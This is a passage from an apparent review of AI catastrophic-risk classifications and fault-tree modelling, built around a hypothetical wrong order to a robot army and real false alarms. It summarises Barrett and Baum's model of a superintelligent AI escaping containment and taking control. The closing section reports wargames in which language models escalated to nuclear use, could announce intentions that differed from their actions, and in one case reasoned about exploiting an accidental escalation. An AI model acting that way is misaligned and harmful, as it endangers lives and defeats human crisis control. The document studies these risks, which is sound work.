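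Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of escalation a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and stocks lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. As evidence that governments might automate retaliation, they cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks. According to reports, the system might one day strike back without human involvement.

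The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's errors faster than people can react. It is weaker evidence about war, because many physical attacks take longer than a trade, which could give people time to intervene, though perhaps not much. But the market recovered quickly, while a flash war would cause deaths that can't be reversed.

The fault in the story is in the detection of an attack, whereas a command error begins with a wrong order. The disaster also needs a second automated force that hits back. But if a robot army attacked a neighbour because of a mistaken order, and the neighbour's forces retaliated automatically, the rest of the story could still follow.

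Placing the story under the AI race helps explain how such an army might come to exist, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger assume one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaders who would accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how officials could knowingly remove the safeguards that would have caught a mistake. Building a stronger force does not prevent such mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, who wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

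The disadvantage is that the accident no longer has its own entry. To find the authors' view of command errors, a reader has to combine the chapters on races and organisations, which give different advice. The first recommends safety regulation, international agreements and human oversight of important decisions, while the second is mostly about how an organisation should run itself.

The review makes one comparison that Turchin and Denkenberger avoid. It argues that an existential catastrophe is most likely to result from countries and companies failing to cooperate to end these races. This judgement covers the whole category, including companies that replace their workers as well as armies, so it does not imply that an accident with a robot army is likely.

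### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection, *The AI Risk Repository*, by copying entries from other people's general classifications of AI risk into a database and sorting them all in the same way. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). In the March 2026 version of the paper, the total is 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

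The team searched an index of academic papers and several collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Together with the references and citations they followed up, these searches produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and moved promising records up the queue. They stopped once the relevant records seemed to have run out, leaving 9,343 unread. This saved a lot of work, but the software's first model ranked one key paper several thousand places down the queue, and the researchers found it only after switching to another model. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People have since recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified.

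To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors. The team excluded book chapters and anything that covered only one sector or one kind of risk. These rules would exclude the chapter on military AI by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, both because it is a book chapter and because its scope is too narrow. The database can include an accident with a robot army only if a general list of AI risks mentions one.

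Five researchers copied the entries into a spreadsheet, keeping the original names and descriptions. Three then coded the entries, with one person responsible for each and the team available for discussion. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people independently extract and code every entry would have reduced errors. They also have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

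Each entry can receive two sets of codes. One set, which the team developed from Yampolskiy's scheme, describes the cause. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these can also be coded as "other". The team could code 1,480 entries this way. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and classed 35% each as intentional and unintentional.

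The other set of codes describes the kind of harm or hazard. It has 24 categories in seven groups. The team could place 1,506 entries in it, and many of the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

A commander's mistaken order is easy to code by cause as human, unintentional and after deployment. If the machines misread a sensible order, the code changes from "human" to "AI". If a fault alters the order before it reaches the machines, the code is probably "other".

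The kind of harm is much harder to code. One category explicitly names autonomous weapons and mass harm, but it belongs to the group "Malicious actors & misuse", and a command error involves no malice. "Lack of capability or robustness" fits machines that misread an order, but not machines that carry out a terrible order correctly. "Competitive dynamics" would cover the rush to deploy the army, and "Multi-agent risks" would cover escalating retaliation between two automated forces. The team recognises that its categories overlap, but coders must choose the single most relevant one.

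This awkwardness probably comes from the scheme's origin. The team started from a 2022 classification of the risks of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In that classification, people do harm by misusing a model. When entries did not fit, the team added categories for system failures, security weaknesses and competition. None of the 24 is for accidents with weapons.

The two sets of codes work better together. A researcher could look for entries that are both about weapons and unintentional, and might find a command error that way even if the coder had put it under malicious use. The MIT AI Risk Repository also became more relevant to robots in December 2025, when it added a classification by Perlo and colleagues of physical, informational, economic and social risks from "embodied" AI. The same update added a 2025 paper by Chin that describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions.

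### One accident in four schemes

The table below separates the three ways a command can go wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss command errors explicitly, as does Yampolskiy. The placements in the last three rows follow the most likely reading of each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | A commander gives the wrong order | The machines misread a sound order | A fault alters the order on its way |
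|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human error | Human error, or the AI's errors and bugs | Human error |
| Yampolskiy | Mistake, after deployment | Mistake, after deployment | Surroundings, after deployment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risks | Organisational risks | Organisational risks |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Other, unintentional, after deployment |
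| Slattery and colleagues, by kind of harm | Weapons and mass harm, under malicious use | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness |

Turchin and Denkenberger list a transmission fault in their human error column because that column covers low-level technical errors that could be blamed on a programmer or operator. How they classify a misread order is less clear, because they count bad programming in a simple AI as human error but also have a separate column for the AI's own errors.

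Real accidents are no easier to classify. Turchin and Denkenberger's example of human error is a self-driving Uber crash in which the safety driver was not watching the road. A page later, they use the same crash to argue that prevention should concentrate on the main contributor, which they identify as the software's poor recognition of pedestrians. Scott and Yampolskiy classify a fatal Uber crash as negligent and trace it to the testing stage. They admit that judgements about human intention and preventability are partly subjective. If experts can disagree this much about a crash that investigators have studied, their classification of an imaginary war should not carry much weight.

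### Whether a catalogue can be complete

Yampolskiy's two times cover every case by definition, because a dangerous AI must have become dangerous either before or after deployment. But the list of failures under those headings may still be incomplete. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) reports that Yampolskiy considered it important to prove formally that a taxonomy is complete. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this for the list of failures, since the proof would have to cover accidents that nobody has imagined.

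Empty cells in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid are therefore ambiguous. For example, the cell where existing software meets the AI's errors and bugs has no entry. Yet they clearly did not think this danger was zero, because they write elsewhere in the paper that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of nuclear near misses.

The empty cells below the command error are also doubtful. A general could give the wrong order to a robot army with human-level intelligence. Smarter machines might carry out the order more effectively, but they might also be more likely to notice the mistake and ask about it, so the risk could rise or fall. The paper does discuss advanced AI that takes commands too literally, but it treats that as a failure of benevolent AI and attributes no disasters in the lower rows of the grid to human error.

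The growth of these lists also suggests that they are unfinished. Turchin wrote in 2015 that publishing earlier maps had almost doubled the amount of information in them. The MIT database has more than doubled since its first release. New classifications may be running out, since half of the documents people recommended up to March 2025 qualified, compared with 9 of the 78 recommended after that. But those nine still added about 200 entries.

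Slattery and colleagues describe their 1,725 entries as "distinct", but they copy each document's entries as they find them, so ten lists that mention the same danger can produce ten entries. They also count both a broad category, such as privacy risks, and the narrower risks inside it. The total is therefore a good measure of how much people have written about AI risk, but a much weaker measure of how many separate things could go wrong.

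The lists are not independent either. Yampolskiy cites Turchin's 2015 diagram and thanks him for comments on a draft. Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and describe his scheme as similar to theirs but less detailed. Slattery and colleagues then built their causal codes on Yampolskiy's scheme. If several of these works include the same danger, one author may have taken it from another.

Another weakness is that catalogues mix causes with outcomes. In the row for robotic brains, a wrong command is an initial cause, killer drones are a type of weapon, the adoption of untested AI is a decision, and an economy that no longer needs humans is a final result. It doesn't make sense to rank these by likelihood, because some could be parts of the same event.

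In one hypothetical case, a government buys command software that nobody has properly tested. An officer sends the robot army an order meant for an exercise, and the software misses the phrase limiting it to one training ground. The robots cross a border, and the neighbouring country's machines retaliate automatically. In Turchin and Denkenberger's grid, this war falls under risk-taking for gain, human error, an AI bug and the interaction of many agents. A reviewer who gave each of these a probability and added them up would count the same war four times.

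MIT FutureTech faced this problem when it asked experts to rate the repository's 24 categories. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the ratings into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* treats overlap between categories as an advantage for someone designing safeguards, since a danger missed under one heading may turn up under another. That seems right. Someone who reads the war above as a human error might add a second officer to check orders, while someone who reads it as an arms race might propose a treaty against automatic retaliation, and both measures would help. Double counting becomes a problem only when reviewers add the categories together.

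Broad categories can hide specific dangers. The MIT database limits this problem by keeping each entry's original wording, so a reader can search for "army" without guessing how the entry was categorized. But the experts rated only whole categories. Their rating for weapons covers malicious hackers and bioweapon makers along with any accidents that coders put there, so it gives no separate figure for wrong commands to robot armies.

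## Tracing how one wrong command could spread

"Wrong command to robotic army" gives too little detail to check. Two people can disagree about it without learning whether their dispute is over how often officers make mistakes, how well a recall signal works, or how a neighbouring state would respond. Engineers handle this by breaking a disaster into smaller events that people can debate, and sometimes measure, one at a time.

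### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from the disaster. The analyst writes the disaster, called the top event, at the top of a diagram and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then repeats the question for each answer until the failures are simple enough to study. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the failures below it have to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

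For the command error, the top event could be "the force keeps attacking people nobody meant to harm". Three failures would sit below it under an AND gate: a wrong order arises, the checks miss it, and the recall fails. The wrong order has its own OR gate, because the commander may give it, the machines may misread a correct order, or a fault may alter a correct one in transmission. The recall failure also has an OR gate, because it occurs if nobody notices the attack in time, the signal does not get through, or the machines do not act on it.

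Engineers call a combination of failures that is just enough to produce the top event a "minimal cut set". In this tree, a careless commander, an inattentive second officer and a blocked recall signal form one. Short cut sets are the most worrying, because if a set has only one member, that failure alone can cause the disaster.

An event tree traces forwards from one event, such as a wrong order, and splits at each safeguard depending on whether the safeguard works. On one branch, a second officer catches the order and nothing happens. On another, the officer misses it but the recall works, and perhaps a few hundred people die. On a third, both fail. Event trees are better than fault trees for separating a small disaster from a large one, though fault trees are better for finding causes.

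Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that both methods were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They warn that the methods assume analysts can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. That assumption is reasonable for equipment whose parts engineers understand well, but it suits language models poorly because they work in open-ended settings, reach decisions in ways people cannot easily inspect, and can produce errors that look like good answers. A robot army would probably fall in between. Analysts could map the network that carries its orders much as they would map a power station, but they could not map software that interprets orders in ordinary language the same way.

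### An early tree for AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a very different danger: an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, takes control from them and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Such an AI is physically possible.
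- People build the first version, which can then improve itself.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

This layout is useful even without numbers, because a critic who thinks containment would work can point to that box and still discuss the rest of the argument. Barrett and Baum also attach possible remedies to particular boxes. For example, boards that review risky research affect whether anyone builds the first version. Many branches include a box for "other" causes, which a tree for the command error would need too.

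In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use, so they drew one labelled "AND/OR?". For instance, they did not know whether safe goals require measures both before and during the AI's self-improvement, or only one of the two. Doubt about the gate can matter more than doubt about the numbers. Suppose two parts of a safety system each fail one time in ten, independently. The system fails 1% of the time if either part can stop the attack alone, but 19% of the time if both must work, as when someone has to notice the problem and a signal has to get through.

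Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. Every condition in their model is either true or false, because they thought rigorous numbers would require much more research. They listed quantifying the model as an important task for later.

### Dimensions and barriers

Two more recent methods also do not give probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six commonly discussed risks on seven dimensions, then models each one as a hazard, an event and a consequence. To illustrate the dimensions, the right-hand column applies their definitions to the command error, which Chin does not cover.

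| Dimension | What it asks | A wrong command to a robot army |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did someone mean to cause the harm? | No |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | It succeeds if it carries out a bad order, and fails if it misreads a good one |
| Entity | Did people, an AI or both cause it? | Any of these |
| Polarity | Did one agent cause it, or several interacting? | One at first, several if others retaliate |
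| Linearity | Did causes follow in a line, or feed back on each other? | A line at first, feedback in a wider war |
| Reach | Did it mainly harm those involved, or outsiders too? | Outsiders |
| Order | Was the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of one? | Direct deaths first, then deaths from retaliation |

The dimensions are useful because each value suggests remedies. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends clearer accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents. For harm with feedback, Chin recommends methods for studying how the parts of a system interact. But the values for the command error change partway through, so it seems better to label each stage separately than to use a single row of labels, which would hide when the accident turns into a war.

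In Chin's second step, the hazard would be a large armed force that one order can reach, the event would be an attack on the wrong people, and the consequence would be their deaths and possibly a war. Chin's own model of geopolitical risk is similar. Its hazard is an unstable international situation, its consequence is war, and almost any event could set off that war. Chin mentions autonomous weapons only briefly, as something that people or AIs could misuse. The paper does not assign probabilities or severity, and Chin notes that each pathway is just one of many scenarios.

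Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter about evidence. They divide a path to catastrophe into transitions, where harm moves from one stage to the next, and barriers that could stop it. They require a separate argument for each transition and for the failure of each barrier. "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway", they write. Proof that armies send wrong orders would therefore not be enough to show that a war would follow, and it would take further evidence to show that such a war would end in human extinction.

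They call their method failure-mode analysis, but they leave out the scores for frequency and ease of detection that engineers usually give each failure. They also give no probability of extinction. These omissions make their analysis hard to use for ranking dangers, but they make gaps in an argument easier to see.

### Six steps from a wrong order to extinction

Applied to the command error, this approach gives a chain of six steps.

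1. **A wrong order arises.** Military records and exercises could show how often this happens. The rate will depend partly on how many orders the force receives.
2. **Checks miss it.** An army could test this by planting mistakes in exercises and counting how many its staff and software catch.
3. **Many machines receive it and act on it.** This depends mostly on how the army has arranged its command system. If no order can reach more than fifty machines, the chain probably ends in a local disaster.
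4. **Recall fails.** Someone has to notice the attack, decide to stop it and get a signal through. Sienicki and Sienicki would count detection as timely only if an effective response is still possible, so an alarm after the attack has finished would not qualify.
5. **Others retaliate.** The attacked state, or an ally, has to treat the accident as deliberate or decide to hit back regardless. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that military errors can look like deliberate acts, and that automation may leave leaders less time to find out.
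6. **Recovery fails.** For extinction, nobody can survive in the long run. People live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so even the collapse of most governments would not be enough.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Armies can rehearse the first four steps, and real accidents offer some evidence about them. War games and past crises offer limited evidence about retaliation. Nobody has observed the last step, and even a long disaster would not prove it because, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, a failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible.

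The steps can also happen in a different order from the one listed. A neighbour's forces might retaliate before anyone tries the recall, and the retaliation might destroy the equipment that sends the recall signal. An analyst would need a separate branch for that case.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates of the real risk. To keep the calculation short, the example assumes that every wrong order that passes the checks reaches the whole force, and it combines retaliation and failed recovery into one final step.

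| Step | Invented number | How often the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong order arises | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Checks miss it | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Recall fails | 0.05 | Once in 2,000 years |
| The attack grows into human extinction | 0.01 | Once in 200,000 years |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.000005 a year, or 5 in a million. Over a century that comes to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, if nothing changes. But a robot army would hardly stay the same for a hundred years. Its owners might improve the checks after a scare, or double the number of machines.

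Each probability after the first must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The 0.05, for example, is the chance that recall fails for a wrong order that has passed the checks, which may differ from the chance that recall fails on an ordinary day. Multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, even if the steps are not independent. Most mistakes come from using an ordinary-day figure instead.

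The 0.1 for missed orders has a similar problem. Suppose half the wrong orders come from commanders and the other half arise later, when a fault alters a message or the machines misread it. A second officer who reads the order as the commander wrote it can catch only the first kind. If the officer misses a tenth of those and all the others, 0.055 wrong orders a year get past the checks instead of 0.01. The risk over a century rises from 0.05% to nearly 0.3%, even though the officer is just as careful as before.

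The last number, 0.01, is the hardest to defend. Turchin and Denkenberger's minimum 1% chance of extinction applies to a disaster that is already a global catastrophe. Using it here assumes that every attack that can't be called off becomes a global catastrophe. If only one in a hundred did, the result would be a hundred times smaller.

### When one fault defeats several safeguards

Suppose the checks and the recall depend on the same communications software. A fault in it stops the second officer from seeing the order and also blocks the recall signal. Recall now fails for half of the wrong orders that get past the checks, instead of one in twenty. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the risk rises tenfold to 5 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.5% a century.

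In engineering, a common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards, or many machines, at once. In a fault tree, the same fault appears under both the missed check and the failed recall. The AND gate above them gives much less protection than it seems to, because that one fault satisfies two of its conditions.

An army could easily overlook the problem if it tested each safeguard separately. For example, staff might try the recall after each of 1,000 wrong orders, including those the checks caught.

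| Out of 1,000 wrong orders | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Checks miss the order | 100 | 100 |
| Recall fails | 50 | 50 |
| Both fail | 5 | 50 |

The checks fail 10% of the time and the recall fails 5% of the time in both columns, so testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both. With the shared fault, however, the recall fails only on orders that the checks have also missed. This is the worst case for these failure rates, because the two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the recall fails.

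A shared fault can also affect the machines themselves. Suppose 1,000 human soldiers each have a 1% chance of misreading an order, independently of one another. About ten will get it wrong, and the others may stop them. If 1,000 robots run the same software, there may instead be a 99% chance that none of them misreads the order and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is ten either way, but a review of catastrophes is concerned with the case where all 1,000 misread the order. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that dependence between failures can make severe losses more likely without changing the average loss.

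They also distinguish a common cause from a cascade. A software fault that disables both the checks and the recall is a common cause. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when the robots' attack destroys the station that transmits the recall signal. The two can occur together, but they need different remedies. Separate equipment helps with a shared fault, while protecting against a cascade requires a recall system that can survive the robots' attack.

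Adding safeguards may not help if they all rely on the same network or people. Five officers who check an order against the same faulty map will probably all approve it. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that analysts learn less from counting safeguards than from examining what those safeguards depend on.

Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk assume that their numbers are independent, which they think is rarely justified. Analysts do this partly because estimating how the numbers are related takes so much work. A model with five numbers has ten pairs that might be related, the six-step chain above has fifteen, and a model with ten numbers has forty-five. Estimating these relationships can also add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose, so Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical case for keeping models small.

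### Combining scenarios with loss estimates

A chain covers only the scenarios its author thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a problem for advanced AI even before anyone assigns probabilities, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Their proposal is meant to move events from the third group into the second.

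It divides the work between two teams. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with estimates for real events, publishes the result and starts another story. The rounds continue as long as another one seems worth its cost.

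The United States already does something similar for terrorism. Under a federal insurance programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter and colleagues would ask for such estimates more often, and for probabilities as well.

The basic calculation multiplies each scenario's frequency by its average loss, then adds up the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot-army accident happens once in 1,000 years and does $2 trillion of damage. Its expected cost is $2 billion a year. An analyst who never wrote scenarios might have a one-in-four chance of thinking of this accident. On average, such analysts would count $500 million of that cost a year and miss $1.5 billion.

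Keeping the teams apart is supposed to prevent vivid writing from distorting judgments of risk. A dramatic account of robots crossing a border can make the event seem likely, and its writer may be slow to notice this effect. Underwriters who had no part in the story can judge it frightening but extremely unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues also want each story to include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In the six-step chain, that could be when somebody doubts the order but has no authority to stop it.

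The command error would be a good test of this method because it needs the detail that Turchin and Denkenberger left out. Carpenter and colleagues name military escalation as a type of AI catastrophe, but their examples, the appropriation and unauthorised control of advanced weapons, are closer to a hijacking than to a commander's mistake.

The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Underwriters cannot check their estimates against real losses, because no such catastrophe has happened. The mathematics allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average out to zero. That seems optimistic, because underwriters may share a blind spot, and further rounds would then repeat the error. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent events, though the researchers accept that real ones can trigger one another. Scenario writers may favour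 dramatic events or ones that resemble what they already know. Published stories could also give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

### False precision

The most common objection to all these calculations is that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks much more reliable than the guesses were. Suppose each of the four invented numbers in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true risk would be about 4% a century if all four were too low and about 0.0006% if all four were too high, so quoting "0.05%" without this range would be misleading. Independent errors would partly cancel, but one analyst's errors may well lean the same way, because someone who is optimistic about the checks is likely to be optimistic about the recall too.

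An analyst can also make almost any disaster look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. If ten steps each have an even chance, multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 1,000. That calculation is valid only if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Leaving out other routes to the same disaster also lowers the estimate. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk.

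Jackson and colleagues report that participants doubted whether complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, and they warn that extra detail can create a "false sense of accuracy". Participants preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for the right order of magnitude. Some reviews use probability bands with the same aim. Sienicki and Sienicki are less opposed to a single figure for extinction risk, but only if it comes with a time period, a definition of the outcome and the assumptions behind it.

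The objection is strong against treating 0.05% as a forecast, but weaker against using the chain to compare safeguards. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree widely about the size of a risk and still agree on which remedy works best, and that this agreement may matter more to a decision than accuracy. In the worked example, giving the recall its own communications system removes the shared fault and cuts the risk to a tenth. The reduction is the same whether wrong orders arise once a decade or once a century, and whatever the chance of extinction afterwards, because those numbers appear in both versions and cancel out. But a defence ministry could not use the comparison to decide how much to spend on the second system, since a tenfold cut is worth far more if the risk starts at 4% than if it starts at 0.0006%.

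## Checking the scenario against real accidents and simulations

The worked example used invented numbers, but several of its steps have happened in real life. Armed forces have reacted to attacks that did not exist, launched a missile by mistake and shot down aircraft from their own side. A trading firm lost control of its software, and its attempts to stop the software made the damage worse. None of these cases went all the way from a wrong order to a catastrophe, so we have to compare them with the scenario one step at a time.

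| Date and place | Fault | What stopped it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US warning centre | Software simulating a Soviet attack fed the live screens | Other warning systems showed no missiles | None, though aircraft took off |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, US warning centre | A computer put false numbers into routine messages | Sensors showed nothing unusual | None, though bomber crews started their engines |
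| 26 September 1983, Soviet warning centre | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false | None |
| 23 March and 2 April 2003, Iraq war | Patriot air defence units took allied aircraft for missiles | Nothing | Three aircrew died |
| 12 October 2007, South Africa | An anti-aircraft gun fired out of control in an exercise | Nobody could react in time | Nine soldiers died |
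| 1 August 2012, US stock market | A faulty software release at Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders | Staff halted it after about 45 minutes | The firm lost more than $460 million |
| 9 March 2022, India and Pakistan | India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan | Nothing stopped the missile, but Pakistan did not retaliate | Damaged property, no deaths |

### False alarms

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was sure the country had to hit back. A minute before he planned to phone Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*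 (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, alongside declassified documents. By the third call, ten fighters were in the air, and the plane from which a president would run a nuclear war had taken off without Carter on board.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, still gives that explanation and says new procedures kept training tapes off the main system. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. It says staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow crossed into the live warning display. The centre's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Banning training tapes from the main system would address an operator's carelessness but not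 an unexplained leak between a test system and a live one.

This is the closest precedent for an exercise order that reaches a live force. However, the false information went to leaders, who had time to question it, whereas a false order goes to the weapons.

The same centre raised false alarms again the following June. Its routine messages reported "000" missiles until a computer replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. No fighters took off this time. The error returned three days later, while technicians were looking for its cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts from unrelated faults, but he saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people would be reading the data.

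The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. If one of the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, he argued, officials might have been more nervous and sent up the bombers, or done something worse. The 1983 Soviet alarm comes close to testing that argument, because it happened when relations with Washington were very bad, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but he admitted that he had not been sure.

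Petrov's judgement partly supports Brown's faith in people. But in all these cases someone had a second source of information, or at least a reason to distrust the first, and a few minutes to use it. A supervisor who sees only what the machine reports and has to decide in seconds would be a much weaker safeguard.

### Weapons that hit their own side

The Patriot accidents show what can happen under those conditions. Patriot is an American air defence system that identifies incoming objects and can fire with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. Ten days later another shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. People were supervising both units. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had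 trained operators to trust the software.

The panel also explained why a rare error was likely to occur. The war involved about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 friendly flights, so there were millions of chances for a unit to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Similarly, an error rate that looks negligible for one order can produce regular accidents in a robot army that receives thousands of orders a day.

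But unlike the robots in the scenario, the Patriot units did not all fail at once. This is mildly reassuring, because many of them shared the same software and so presumably the same weaknesses. A shared weakness causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it everywhere at the same time. The Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft at different times because the aircraft arrived separately, whereas an order broadcast to a whole army would trigger a shared weakness in every robot at once.

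The South African accident is weaker evidence than its frequent mention in discussions of killer robots suggests. The official inquiry attributed it to a mechanical failure, although early press reports had blamed the gun's computer. The case does show how little time there may be for a recall. The gun killed nine people and wounded 14 others before anyone could intervene, and a safeguard that needed even ten seconds would have been too slow.

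### A missile fired by mistake

India's accident is the best real test of whether a country will retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. The missile landed well inside Pakistan, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested and complained that India had not warned it at once, but it did not fire back. India publicly acknowledged the launch only two days later, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

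RAND researchers expect this kind of restraint to be normal. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, lists accidental military action by an AI as one of six routes to war. It concludes that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

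Pakistan's response fits that view, but the accident was an easy case because it involved one missile, killed nobody, and happened in peacetime. A government that had just lost 50,000 people to thousands of foreign machines, which might still be attacking, would be under far more pressure and would probably not wait two days for an explanation.

### Losing control in under an hour

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, was installing new trading software on eight servers when a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and activated an old, unused program, which kept buying and selling because it didn't register that the orders had already been filled. The firm made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to carry out 212 customer orders.

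Staff made the problem worse when they tried to stop the program, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. They first blamed the new software and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run the old program as well. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

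Knight's experience adds another cause of failed recall to the fault tree for the command error. The people in charge may misdiagnose the fault and send an instruction that spreads it. Army officers could do this if, for example, they thought intruders had sent the wrong order and switched every machine to a backup system that contained the real fault.

A market has advantages that a battlefield lacks. Regulators can close an exchange, and investors rescued Knight with new money within days. Even so, Scott and Yampolskiy point out that the measures taken after the Flash Crash of 2010 did not prevent more flash crashes in 2015.

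### Language models as national leaders

One accidental missile is little evidence about retaliation, so researchers have also run simulations in which language models play national leaders. A policy brief from Stanford's HAI institute summarises an early wargame, from 2024, in which five models made decisions for rival countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the set-up as a 14-day crisis in which models responded to one another by choosing from 27 fixed options, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict.

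Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o3-mini.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 simulated games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one.

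Payne also built something very like a command error into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The affected leader knew about the accident, but the rival saw only the attack. Two of the three all-out wars began this way. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited". Some models tried to use their accidents to their advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

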